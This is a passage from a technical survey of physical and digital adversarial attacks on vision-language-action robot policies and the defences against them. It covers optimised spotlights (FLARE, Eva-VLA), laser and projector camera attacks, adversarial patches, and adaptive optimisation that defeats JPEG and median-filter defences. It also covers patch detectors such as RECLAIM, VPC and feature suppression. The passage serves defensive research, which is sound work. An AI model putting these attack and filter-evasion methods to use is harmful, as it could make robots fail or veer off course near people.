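| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 30.2% |

Across all ten policies, changes in lighting reduced performance by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 62 for changes in the camera's viewpoint and 60 for changes in the robot's starting pose. But the drop from lighting ranged from 6 to 72 points, and for NORA it was larger than the drop from a new starting pose.

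Fei and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the wrist camera, arguing that lighting changes its close-up view less. When they blacked out the main camera, policies with a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. The comparison between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT fits this explanation, since the version with a wrist camera lost 11 points and the one without lost 27. The wrist camera can't be the only reason, though, because the version without it still succeeded far more often than OpenVLA, which also sees only the main view.

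Policies have since improved on this benchmark. *MambaAct* (2026) reports 95.2% success on its lighting tasks. Results on real robots are more mixed. In *Robust-WAM* (2026), FastWAM learned three tasks under white light. Its average success then fell from 64% to 27% under one coloured light and to 37% under another. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) found that coloured light hurt performance especially in tasks where the robot had to identify specific blocks. By contrast, *Look Before Acting* (2026) reports near-perfect success for its own policy under unseen lighting.

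### A spotlight as the attack

An attacker can search for the most harmful light instead of waiting for a bad one. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, modelled a simulated light whose brightness at a point $z$ is

$$L(z) = I \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - (x,y)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $(x,y)$ is its centre, $\sigma$ its spread and $I$ its intensity. They sampled ten settings at a time, shifted the sampling towards the most harmful ones, and repeated this for 50 rounds. OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO was 23.5% in normal light, 38% with random settings and 63% with optimised ones. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the figures were only 4%, 5% and 12%. The search could not change the light's colour.

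FLARE, the attack of Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, adds colour. It controls a spotlight with six settings: hue, saturation, brightness of the colour, intensity, height and the width of the beam. The lamp points at the centre of the workspace, and its settings stay the same in every episode. The attacker needs no access to the policy's parameters, only the ability to run it and watch the arm. Each episode receives the score

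$$L = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \|\mathbf{P}_t - \mathbf{P}'_t\| + 2\,\|\mathbf{P}_T - \mathbf{P}'_T\| + 5\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}$$

where $\mathbf{P}_t$ and $\mathbf{P}'_t$ are the positions of the robot's hand at step $t$ in normal light and under the spotlight, $S$ is the maximum number of steps, and $T$ is the final step. $\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}$ is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The attack therefore rewards settings that drive the arm far off course, not only those that make it fail.

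The search tries 300 settings. The first 50 are random, and a form of Bayesian optimisation then uses the scores so far to choose the rest. To save time, each trial covers only five of a suite's ten tasks, and successive trials alternate between the two halves. The search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card, depending on the suite.

The main target was SmolVLA, a small flow-matching policy. The table gives average success rates over the Spatial, Object and Long suites in simulation. To defend the "varied colours" version, Watanabe and colleagues randomly altered the colours of its training images. The last column shows results from a separate test in normal light, with the colour removed from the camera images.

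| Policy | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 76.3% | 15.2% | 0% | 3.3% |
| SmolVLA, varied colours | 73.1% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| OpenVLA | 67.9% | – | 7.7% | – |

A random spotlight caused about 80% of SmolVLA's total loss in performance, so most of the damage required no optimisation. Optimising the light did make the failures more severe. On the Long suite, the arm's average deviation in failed episodes was 36 cm with the optimised light and 18.5 cm with random ones, and the largest single deviation was 115.5 cm. The exact objective mattered little, since removing any one of its three terms still left success on the Object suite at zero.

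The OpenVLA experiment had no random-spotlight control, and ordinary lighting changes in *LIBERO-Plus* had already reduced the model's success rate to 4.4%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that these policies generalise poorly to new lighting and are not vulnerable only to sophisticated attacks.

### How a defence taught the robot to ignore colour

Training on varied colours may be a less complete defence than it looks in simulation, because the LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to tell two objects of the same shape apart by colour. In the greyscale test, the defended policy did just as well without colour, which means it could solve these tasks from shapes and positions alone.

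The hues in the training images could shift by up to 180 degrees in either direction around the colour wheel. A shift of 120 degrees turns a red ball green and a blue ball red. If the instruction is "pick up the red ball", the demonstration now shows the robot picking up a green ball and leaving a red one behind. After training on enough such examples, colour no longer helps the policy predict the right action.

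Watanabe and colleagues tested this on a real SO-101 arm with two tasks, one with a single red ball and another in which the robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball. The robot had a main camera and a wrist camera, both with automatic exposure and white balance. The researchers used FLARE in simulation to generate red, green and blue spotlights, then used the one that did the most harm on the robot. They ran 40 trials per condition with one ball and 80 with two.

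| Policy and training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, undefended | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, varied colours | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, undefended | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, varied colours | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
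| $\pi_{0.5}$, ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

With varied colours, SmolVLA's success on the two-ball task in normal light fell from the undefended policy's 78.8% to 48.8%. It completed the task 39 times and grasped the wrong ball 37 times, about what one would expect if it chose at random. The undefended policy grasped the wrong ball only twice.

### What ChromaGuard keeps

ChromaGuard, the defence that Watanabe and colleagues propose, varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness as widely as before but leaves hue unchanged. In principle, the policy should train on the worst setting within these limits:

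$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\phi \in \Phi} \mathcal{L}(f_w(T(x;\phi)), y)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the policy's weights, $T(x;\phi)$ is the training image $x$ altered by $\phi$, $y$ is the correct action, and $\Phi$ contains only alterations that preserve hue. Finding the worst alteration for every image would take too much computation, so the method samples alterations at random. This makes it ordinary data augmentation with a restricted range, which adds almost no computation to training.

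It may seem odd that a policy can resist coloured light without training on shifted hues. But a coloured lamp doesn't rotate the colour wheel. To a first approximation, it multiplies each colour channel:

$$\text{pixel}_c = \text{reflectance}_c \times \text{light}_c, \qquad c \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}$$

When a pure red lamp is the only light, a red ball looks bright red and a blue ball looks dark red, so the two differ mainly in brightness. A policy therefore needs to cope with large changes in brightness more than with changes in hue, such as red turning into green. This is only a partial explanation, because real rooms have other lights and the camera's white balance also alters the colours.

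The ablations fit this explanation fairly well. When Watanabe and colleagues stopped varying brightness as well as hue, two-ball success under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 60.0%. With narrower ranges for saturation and brightness, it fell to 45.0%. Leaving saturation unchanged lowered it only slightly, to 87.5%. None of these versions grasped the wrong ball in normal light, so colour recognition seems to depend on preserving hue. ChromaGuard also worked on a harder choice between red and pink objects, with 82.5% success in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight.

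The evidence for $\pi_{0.5}$ is weaker. With ChromaGuard, it picked the right ball 41 times and the wrong one 39 times in normal light, and it chose no better without the defence. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause. The policy may also have made little use of the instruction, a weakness that Fei and colleagues found in several other policies. Either way, these results can't show whether ChromaGuard preserves colour recognition, because $\pi_{0.5}$ showed little ability to choose the right colour even without the defence.

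The real-robot trials included no random spotlight, and Watanabe and colleagues did not test lights that change over time or an attacker who adapts to the robot's behaviour. They present FLARE and ChromaGuard as tools for analysis, not as a definitive attack and defence.

### Lasers and projectors

Light can also attack the camera directly. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, tested six attacks on cameras, three of which use light:

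- Laser blinding shines a strong laser into the lens until the sensor saturates.
- Light projection adds a false image, either by projecting it onto the scene or by shining it into the lens.
- Laser colour strips exploit the way many cameras record an image row by row. A laser that flashes quickly enough hits some rows and misses others, which leaves coloured stripes.

For blinding and projection, the researchers recorded the light's pattern with a real camera and added it to the simulator's images at three strengths. They simulated the stripes with a published method. They then attacked a real Franka arm as it moved a block. Each cell below gives the success rate in simulation at the highest strength, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, followed by the number of successes in ten real trials.

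| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5%; 5 | 97.1%; 8 | 94.2%; 10 | 85.5%; 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0 | 47.6%; 0 | 52.8%; 0 | 61.3%; 0 |
| Light projection | 39.3%; 0 | 93.3%; 1 | 91.2%; 1 | 84.2%; 0 |
| Laser colour strips | 5.9%; 0 | 83.0%; 0 | 76.1%; 3 | 77.5%; 0 |

In tests by Lu, Chen and colleagues, a projected image hardly affected three of the four policies in simulation but made nearly every attempt on the real robot fail. For projection, this contradicts the strong agreement they see between simulation and reality. Simulating projection by adding a recorded pattern to an image may leave out much of how a projector affects the camera and the scene. The policies had also learned the real task from only one hour of demonstrations, which may have made them more fragile.

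Retraining on a mixture that included 30% attacked data raised OpenVLA's success at medium strength from 24% to 68% under laser stripes, but only from 42% to 45% under projection.

These trials come closest to projecting an adversarial patch at a VLA policy. The projected images had patterns, unlike FLARE's plain spotlight, but were not optimised to mislead the policy. The trials did not include plain light of the same brightness for comparison, so it is unclear whether the patterns mattered. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes earlier projector attacks on image-recognition networks, but there appears to be no published test of an optimised, projected pattern against a VLA policy.

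### Printed patches under changed light

There also appears to be no published experiment that varies the light on a printed patch and measures its effect on a VLA policy. Han and colleagues mention lighting variations among the conditions their printed patch faced, but did not change the light in a controlled way. Ye and colleagues calibrated their patch's colours for printing, but this does not test the patch under different lamps. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) and Liu, Ruan and colleagues studied both lighting and patches, but as separate threats. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested whether a patch detector works under changed lighting, not whether the patch still makes the robot fail.

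The separate results on light and patches can't fill this gap, because a new lamp may distort the patch's colours but may also make the policy itself fail more often. Suppose a patch raises the failure rate from 20% to 90% in white light and from 70% to 95% in purple light. The failure rate with the patch is higher in purple light, but the patch adds only 25 percentage points there, compared with 70 in white light. A useful experiment would therefore need trials with no patch, a random patch and an optimised patch under every light.

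The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who used textured objects to attack a small network with a wrist camera, not a VLA policy. They varied the lighting while optimising the texture. In simulation, the failure rate was 81% in normal light, 85% in bright light and 72% in dim light. On the real robot, which they tested in two settings, it was 60% to 70% in dim light and 67% to 73% in bright light. It fell to 50% in both settings when an LED monitor cast moving light on the scene, and the robot went to the adversarial object in only 33% to 37% of those trials.

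Bright light did not weaken these objects, but *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that it weakened printed patches against object detectors. Even the direction of the effect may therefore depend on the attack and the victim model.

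## Smoothing, compressing and adding noise to the camera image

A robot's owner can blur, compress or add noise to each camera image before the policy receives it, hoping to damage a patch more than the rest of the scene. These defences require no retraining and no knowledge of where the patch is, but their results vary widely. JPEG compression made almost no difference to one attack on OpenVLA, but it reduced the success rate of DRIFT, the attack on flow-matching policies, from near-total to almost zero on three of the four LIBERO suites.

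### What each filter removes

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, in which the closest pixels count most. This weakens fine patterns much more than broad ones. If stripes repeat every $p$ pixels, the share of their contrast that survives is

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. With $\sigma = 2$, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast and those that repeat every 8 pixels keep 29%. Stripes that repeat every 28 pixels, twice the width of one of OpenVLA's image tiles, keep 90%.

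Median blur sorts the values in a small square window and keeps the middle one. It removes isolated odd pixels but leaves most edges sharp.

JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from uniform to very fine. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \text{round}(c/q)$$

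The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, and a lower quality setting makes every step larger. At quality 50, common software uses a step of 99 for the finest brightness pattern, so a strength of 40 becomes 0 and a strength of 400 becomes 396. At quality 95, the step is about 10, so neither strength is rounded to 0.

Reducing the number of colour levels rounds the pixel values. An ordinary image has 8 bits per colour channel, or 256 levels. Reducing this to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 apart. Adding random noise may disrupt a pattern that depends on exact pixel values, although it removes nothing from the image.

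### Why patches are harder to filter than faint noise

These filters come from research on image classifiers, where the attack was often faint noise over the whole image. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), for example, tests blur, JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and other filters on classifiers, against only this kind of noise.

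Faint noise is limited to small changes in each pixel. Pan and colleagues' noise against $\pi_{0.5}$, for instance, changed each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255. If such noise raises a pixel value from 100 to 103, 3-bit colour rounds both values to 109 and the change disappears. A patch has no such limit, so it can raise the same pixel from 100 to 220, which rounds to 219 and preserves nearly all of the change.

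An attacker can also build a patch from large blocks of colour. The left grid shows a grey surface (value 100) with one bright pixel and a bright block three pixels wide. The right grid shows the same surface after a 3 × 3 median filter.

$$\begin{bmatrix}
100&100&100&100&100&100&100&100\\
100&100&100&100&220&220&220&100\\
100&220&100&100&220&220&220&100\\
100&100&100&100&220&220&220&100\\
100&100&100&100&100&100&100&100
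\end{bmatrix}
\rightarrow
\begin{bmatrix}
100&100&100&100&100&100&100&100\\
100&100&100&100&100&220&100&100\\
100&100&100&100&220&220&220&100\\
100&100&100&100&100&220&100&100\\
100&100&100&100&100&100&100&100
\end{bmatrix}$$

The window around the single bright pixel contains eight values of 100 and one of 220, so the median is 100 and the pixel disappears. At a corner of the block, only four of the nine values are 220, so the corner disappears too. In the middle of each side, six of the nine are 220, so the pixel stays bright, as does the centre of the block.

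A larger window would erase this block. The centre of a lone square survives if the square fills more than half of the window. A 9 × 9 filter therefore erases squares up to 6 pixels wide, but leaves at least part of any square 7 or more pixels wide. A 50 × 50 patch has room for 49 of these 7-pixel squares.

Random noise has a similar weakness. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), typically shifts each pixel by about 25 levels out of 255. But these shifts largely cancel out over one of OpenVLA's tiles, which contains 14 × 14 pixels. They change the tile's average brightness by less than 2 levels, so the noise would hardly change a pattern of tile-sized blocks.

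### Filters against patches on OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues tested four filters at several strengths:

| Filter | Settings, weakest to strongest | Effect at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 50 to 10 | In common software, rounding steps are five times as large as at quality 50 |
| Median blur | 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels | Lone squares up to 6 pixels wide disappear |
| Fewer colour levels | 6 to 3 bits | Each channel has 8 levels instead of 256 |
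| Added noise | Standard deviation 0.01 to 0.1 | Pixels typically shift by about 25 levels |

They plotted the policy's failure rates on patched and clean images against each filter's strength, and concluded that their attack could escape most of the defences. "Most" implies that some filter helped at some setting, but they do not say which one in the text. They also give no failure rates there, and do not discuss how much the filters harmed the policy when there was no patch.

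*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* gives exact figures for two filters. The table shows the failure rate averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with patches optimised on the first 30 frames of an episode.

| Filter | Failure rate with patch |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 79.2% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 2 | 80.2% |

Neither filter was of practical use, but filtering may still have damaged the patch's pattern. If blurring weakened the patch but also made OpenVLA worse at its tasks, the two effects could have cancelled out and left the failure rate near 80%. The paper reports no failure rates for filtered images without a patch, which would help test this explanation.

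DURA's natural-looking patches also withstood strong filtering. When Han and colleagues compressed the images to JPEG quality 10, OpenVLA still failed in 90% of episodes and $\pi_0$-FAST in all of them. Compression this heavy probably causes some failures by itself, so the patch may not be responsible for the whole 90%. With fewer colour levels or added noise, the failure rates were 98% to 100%. Han and colleagues found that DURA's patches were smoother than patches made by optimising pixels directly, so a filter has less fine detail to remove.

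### JPEG compression against DRIFT

Tae and Lee tested JPEG compression at quality settings of 95, 75, 50, 30 and 10, with 100 episodes per suite at each. For each setting, they calculated ASR as the share of the policy's successes that the patch removed, so failures caused by compression alone did not count.

| JPEG quality | Spatial and Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or higher | 75–100% | 38–94% | – |
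| About 50–60 or lower | 0–12% | 0–12% | Falls to 16–21% |

Strong compression made the patch about as harmless as a random patch on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. On uncompressed images, random patches had an ASR of 0.3% to 7.7% across these suites and the two policies, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$.

On the Long suite, however, ASR levelled off at 16% to 21%, even at quality 10. Random patches had an ASR of about 9% to 11% on this suite, so the patch blocking the camera's view may explain around half of the remaining ASR. The rest may be due to task length, since even a weakened patch has more chances to spoil a long task. With only 100 episodes per setting, some of it could also be chance.

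### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is the texture of the patches. Tae and Lee kept DRIFT's patch at the same pixels throughout optimisation and testing, so its pattern could rely on details only one pixel wide. Wang and colleagues rotated and sheared their patches at random during optimisation. Each rotation redraws the pattern on a new pixel grid, which tends to eliminate patterns that depend on single pixels. JPEG removes the fine detail that DRIFT's patch could rely on and keeps more of the coarse structure that random rotation favours.

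JPEG compression may also weaken DRIFT by removing colour detail, since JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness and DRIFT seems to benefit from colour. When Tae and Lee restricted the patch to shades of grey, it could still reach an ASR of 100%, but its pixels had to differ from the starting grey by about twice as much as those of a colour patch. If the loss of colour detail is what weakens the patch, the grey version should survive compression better, but they did not report how well it does.

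DRIFT's patch was also smaller. It covered 2% of the wrist camera's image, and the policy still received a clean view from the main camera, whereas the patches against OpenVLA covered 3.5% to 5% of the only image the policy had. A small patch may fail when it is only slightly weakened. DRIFT also stops working abruptly once its pixel values are limited too tightly, so a filter may stop the attack without removing the whole pattern.

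No filter can restore what lies behind a patch. Xu and colleagues found, using random patches, that covering part of the view harms OpenVLA more than $\pi_0$. This matters especially for the partial-observation attack, whose patch may hide the objects the robot needs, so even a filter that turned the pattern plain grey might leave many of those failures.

The policy's design probably isn't the main explanation, though. $\pi_0$-FAST shares $\pi_0$'s vision-language model, yet it failed every episode with DURA's patches at JPEG quality 10, so the way $\pi_0$ processes images does not by itself make compression a good defence. DURA's and DRIFT's patches differ in texture, and the two policies produce actions differently, so running both patches on the same policy with the same filter would be a more direct test.

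### The cost when there is no patch

A filter alters every image, whether or not a patch is in view. Tae and Lee report that $\pi_0$-type policies keep working under compression, with clean success rates between 71% and 100% across all suites and quality settings. They use this to argue that the drop in ASR is real and not a side effect of breaking the policy.

That argument is sound, but a success rate of 71% is still a considerable drop. Without compression, both of their policies succeeded in at least 87% of clean episodes on every suite. Success therefore fell by at least 16 points for at least one combination of suite and quality setting, although chance may account for part of this. ASR doesn't reflect such losses because it is calculated only from the clean episodes that still succeed after compression. If compression lowers clean success from 87% to 71% and the patch then has an ASR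 of 20%, the robot completes about 57% of its tasks with the patch in view and 71% without it.

Adding noise can reduce task success much more. Heavy random noise alone made OpenVLA fail almost every task in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, so using that much as a defence would cause the failures it was meant to prevent.

How much filtering harms performance also depends on the visual detail a task requires. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on simulated control agents that use world models, found that filters helped more when an agent had to slide a plate than when it had to balance a pole on a cart. Smoothing leaves the plate's rough position visible, but it can blur the thin pole. For a robot arm, the equivalent might be a thin handle or the gap between the gripper's fingers. An average over many tasks could hide severe losses on the few that depend on fine detail.

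### Attackers who plan for the filter

In all of the results so far, the attackers had not optimised their patches against the filter. Earlier research on classifiers showed that such results can be misleading, because median filtering helped against fixed attacks but failed once attackers took it into account.

Planning for a filter takes only a small change to the optimisation. If $F$ is the filter, the attacker looks for

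$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,J(F(x'(\delta)); \pi)\,]$$

where $x'(\delta)$ is the image with patch $\delta$, $\pi$ is the policy and $J$ measures how far the attack has got. The attacker filters each patched image before running the policy, so only patterns that survive the filter improve the score.

The attacker can easily calculate gradients through blurring, because a small change in a pixel leads to a small, predictable change in the blurred image. Rounding is harder to handle because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to improve the patch. A common solution is to round normally when running the policy, but to calculate the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. For random noise, the attacker averages over many samples, as they would for random rotations.

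Tae and Lee ran this test on DRIFT by including JPEG compression in the optimisation. At quality 50, ASR rose from 2% with the ordinary patch to 28.7% with the adaptive one, still far below the nearly 100% the attack reached without compression. Tae and Lee therefore consider JPEG a simple mitigation that requires no training, but not a general defence against adaptive attackers.

The 28.7% figure is best read as a minimum for what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because it comes from one adaptive attack at one quality setting. Tae and Lee do not report trying a larger patch to overcome the compression, as they did against the more resistant $\pi_{0.5}$.

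*ARB4WM* found a similar weakness in its control agents. Adaptive attackers removed more of the benefit of JPEG compression and median filtering than of added noise. The paper attributes this to JPEG and median filtering being fixed operations that an attacker can model. Noise lost less mainly because it had offered so little protection, and in some cases it made the agent perform worse.

A patch may also get past a filter that the attacker didn't plan for. Printing and distance remove fine detail from a patch before any filter runs, so patterns coarse enough to survive them should also be harder to remove with mild blurring or compression. The strong protection that Tae and Lee measured against digitally pasted patches may therefore not apply to patches designed for printing.

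## Finding and suppressing a patch while the robot runs

A defence can look for a patch and then change only the part of the image, or of the policy's internal calculations, that the patch affects, rather than filtering every image. Three systems from October and November 2026 do this without retraining the policy. RECLAIM checks where the policy attends, visual-proprioceptive consistency (VPC) compares the image with the robot's joint sensor readings, and Detect and Suppress monitors a feature inside the network.

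The idea of editing a policy's camera images during a task is slightly older than the first patch attack on a VLA policy. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced BYOVLA to deal with clutter. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task, and a second model outlines them. BYOVLA then blurs each object, or adds noise to each background, and measures how far the policy's planned movement shifts. It paints over an object if the shift exceeds 2 mm, and recolours a background if the shift exceeds 1 mm.

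In a toy kitchen, clutter lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored 20 to 25 of them. The clutter was ordinary objects from the policy's training data, so these trials don't show whether BYOVLA would remove an optimised patch. BYOVLA can also edit only the objects that GPT-4o lists, and GPT-4o missed some of the clutter.

### RECLAIM: following the policy's attention

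Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the policy itself to find the patch, with no outside model. They start from Xu and colleagues' finding that a patch draws OpenVLA's attention away from the arm and the objects. High attention alone doesn't identify a patch, because the gripper and the objects attract attention too. RECLAIM therefore tests each suspicious region before it edits the image:

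1. It finds tiles that receive high and steady attention over time. From the joint angles and the camera's position, it calculates which tiles the arm and gripper should cover, and gives these less weight. A tile full of robot keeps about 37% of its score. The system then selects up to five suspicious regions.
2. It tries nine edits on each region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the policy on the edited images.
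3. It applies the best edit for the next 20 steps, then repeats the search. Edits that worked recently compete with the new ones.

The score for an edit is

$$J = \frac{m_0 - m}{m_0} + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s + |\Delta H|}$$

where $m_0$ and $m$ are the shares of attention on the region before and after the edit. $\Delta H$ measures how much more certain the policy becomes about its next action, and $s$ is a scale taken from normal images. An edit that cuts a region's share of attention from 40% to 10% scores 0.75 on the first term. The second term can never add more than 0.3, so attention dominates. RECLAIM also requires that a different type of edit to the same region has a similar effect on attention elsewhere. If no edit qualifies, the image stays as it is.

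Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA with 50 × 50 patches over background areas, using 240 episodes for each attack. The table shows success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Image | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75% | 67.50% |
| Patch with shuffled pixels | 69.58% | 61.25% |
| UADA | 0% | 52.92% |
| EDPA | 3.33% | 53.75% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 54.58% |
| UPA | 8.75% | 38.33% |

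Shuffling the UADA patch's pixels made it harmless, so covering the background doesn't lower OpenVLA's success rate here, and a perfect defence could reach a success rate of about 69%. RECLAIM recovered more than three-quarters of the lost success under UADA, EDPA and UPA-RFAS, but only half under UPA. The paper doesn't explain the difference. UPA's patch may attract less attention, which would make it harder to find.

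The benefit has not yet carried over to another policy. On NORA, UADA lowered success from 61.25% to 37.08%, and RECLAIM raised it only to 40.12%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

RECLAIM depends on keeping an edit in place from one step to the next. When it searched again at every step and kept nothing from earlier steps, success under UADA fell to 4.17%, even though it ran the policy more than four times as often. Its edits also matched the patch's position much less closely. When it greyed out every suspicious region without testing the edits, success was 7.08%. Leaving out the discount for the robot's own tiles lowered success by only 2.5 percentage points.

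Zhu and colleagues also tried two patch removers from image-recognition research. PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings, refines their outlines with a segmentation model and blacks them out. APEX also uses a segmentation model, but fills the region with generated content. The table compares them under UADA, though Zhu and colleagues ran APEX on only two suites.

| Defence | Success, all suites | Success, Object and Goal | Average time per step |
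|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.27 s |
| PAD | 40.8% | 59.2% | 2.4 s |
| APEX | – | 47.5% | 6.3 s |
| RECLAIM | 52.9% | 67.5% | 0.55 s |

PAD did fairly well for a method that uses no information about the robot or its task. Its main drawback is that it is slow, even after Zhu and colleagues accelerated it. They estimate the original would take more than ten seconds per step. They report no tests of PAD or APEX on images without a patch, so it is unclear how often either would black out or repaint something the robot needs to see.

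### VPC: checking the image against the joint sensors

A patch can change how a policy represents the robot in an image, but it can't change the readings from the robot's joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses these readings as an independent check. (Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own position.)

VPC first calculates which tiles the wrist and gripper should occupy, using the joint angles, the robot's 3D shape and the camera's calibration. It then estimates where the policy's image features place the robot. To prepare for this, the defender collects features from 1,000 clean frames per suite and records the average and normal variation of robot tiles and background tiles. During a task, VPC gives each tile a weight $w_k$, which is high if the tile's features fit the robot group much better than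 the background group. The weights add up to 1. The mismatch is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from tile $k$ to the nearest tile where the robot should be. If all the weight lies on the real robot, $D$ is zero. If a patch eight tiles away takes 10% of the weight, $D$ rises to $\sqrt{0.1 \times 64}$, or about 2.5 tiles.

When $D$ exceeds a threshold, VPC calculates which pixels outside the robot's expected position contribute most to the mismatch. It blocks the tiles containing those pixels one at a time, so that the encoder's other tiles can't draw information from them. It stops when $D$ falls below the threshold or when it reaches a limit on blocked tiles.

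The VPC paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked frame gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The paper compares VPC with five detectors that don't use joint readings, three of which appear below. The "extra arm" is an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a second robot arm.

| Detector | What it looks for | OpenVLA, patches | OpenVLA, extra arm | $\pi_0$, patches | $\pi_0$, extra arm |
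|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPC | Robot features in the wrong place | 0.990–0.999 | 0.974 | 0.986–0.998 | 0.950 |
| Deep kNN | Unusual features | 0.942–0.994 | 0.781 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.713 |
| Jedi | Regions with unusually high entropy | 0.929–0.984 | 0.501 | 0.931–0.985 | 0.497 |
| ARMOR | Unusual attention | 0.829–0.959 | 0.509 | 0.439–0.921 | 0.477 |

On optimised patches, VPC is only slightly better than Deep kNN on OpenVLA and slightly worse on $\pi_0$. Its clear advantage is with the extra arm, which is hard for the other detectors to find because it looks natural. ARMOR did no better than guessing on $\pi_0$ with EDPA and UPA-RFAS patches. RECLAIM may have the same weakness because it also relies on attention, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it on that policy.

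The paper also adds evidence on whether patches work by imitating robot arms. UADA's patch produced strong robot-like features at its location, and UPA-RFAS had a similar effect, although Lu and colleagues thought the UPA-RFAS patches looked like no particular object. A patch may therefore produce robot-like features in the encoder even if it doesn't look like a robot to people.

VPC restored most of the lost performance in simulation. All eight attacks cut OpenVLA's average success rate to 5% or less, and the defence raised it to between 60% and 65%, compared with 68% without a patch. For the four attacks that RECLAIM also faced, the defended rates were 61.5% to 64.3%, higher than RECLAIM's in every case, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different patches and positions. On $\pi_0$, VPC raised success from 21% to 89% under VLA-Hijack, the attack that suppresses the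 real arm's features, and from 45% to 83% with the extra arm. EDPA and UPA-RFAS did much less damage to $\pi_0$, and VPC restored success to about its normal 92%.

The real-robot trials used OpenVLA on a WidowX arm, which had to pick up a yellow duck and put it in a blue bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. With the defence on, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the patch, and VPC detected the patch in every trial. The improvement is much too large to be chance, but it comes from one task and one patch. The paper doesn't report the false alarm rate on the real robot, so the perfect detection rate is hard to interpret.

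VPC was not the first system to compare a policy's images with the robot's joints. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, had done so a few months earlier, and raised $\pi_0$'s success from 49.3% to 90.3% when a checker pattern covered part of the image. They had not optimised the pattern to mislead the policy, and it was partly transparent. ActFovea recovers the hidden pixels by subtraction:

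$$\hat{x} = \frac{p - \alpha q}{1 - \alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the pixel in the camera image, $q$ is the pattern's colour and $\alpha$ is its opacity. Printed paper is opaque, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The method therefore can't reconstruct what lies behind a printed patch.

### Detect and Suppress: turning down one internal feature

Horiba and colleagues intervene inside the network instead of changing the image. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a learned list. They then switch a UADA patch on and off while the robot works, and pick the feature whose activity follows the patch most consistently.

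A separate probe decides when to intervene. It is a single weighted sum of the activity in an earlier layer, converted to a probability that a patch is in view. When this probability exceeds a threshold, the defence changes each of the layer's vectors $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \lambda z d$$

where $d$ is the direction that represents the chosen feature, $z$ is how active the feature is, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the intervention. In the main tests, $\lambda$ was 0.2 to 0.3, so the defence removed 20% to 30% of the feature's contribution.

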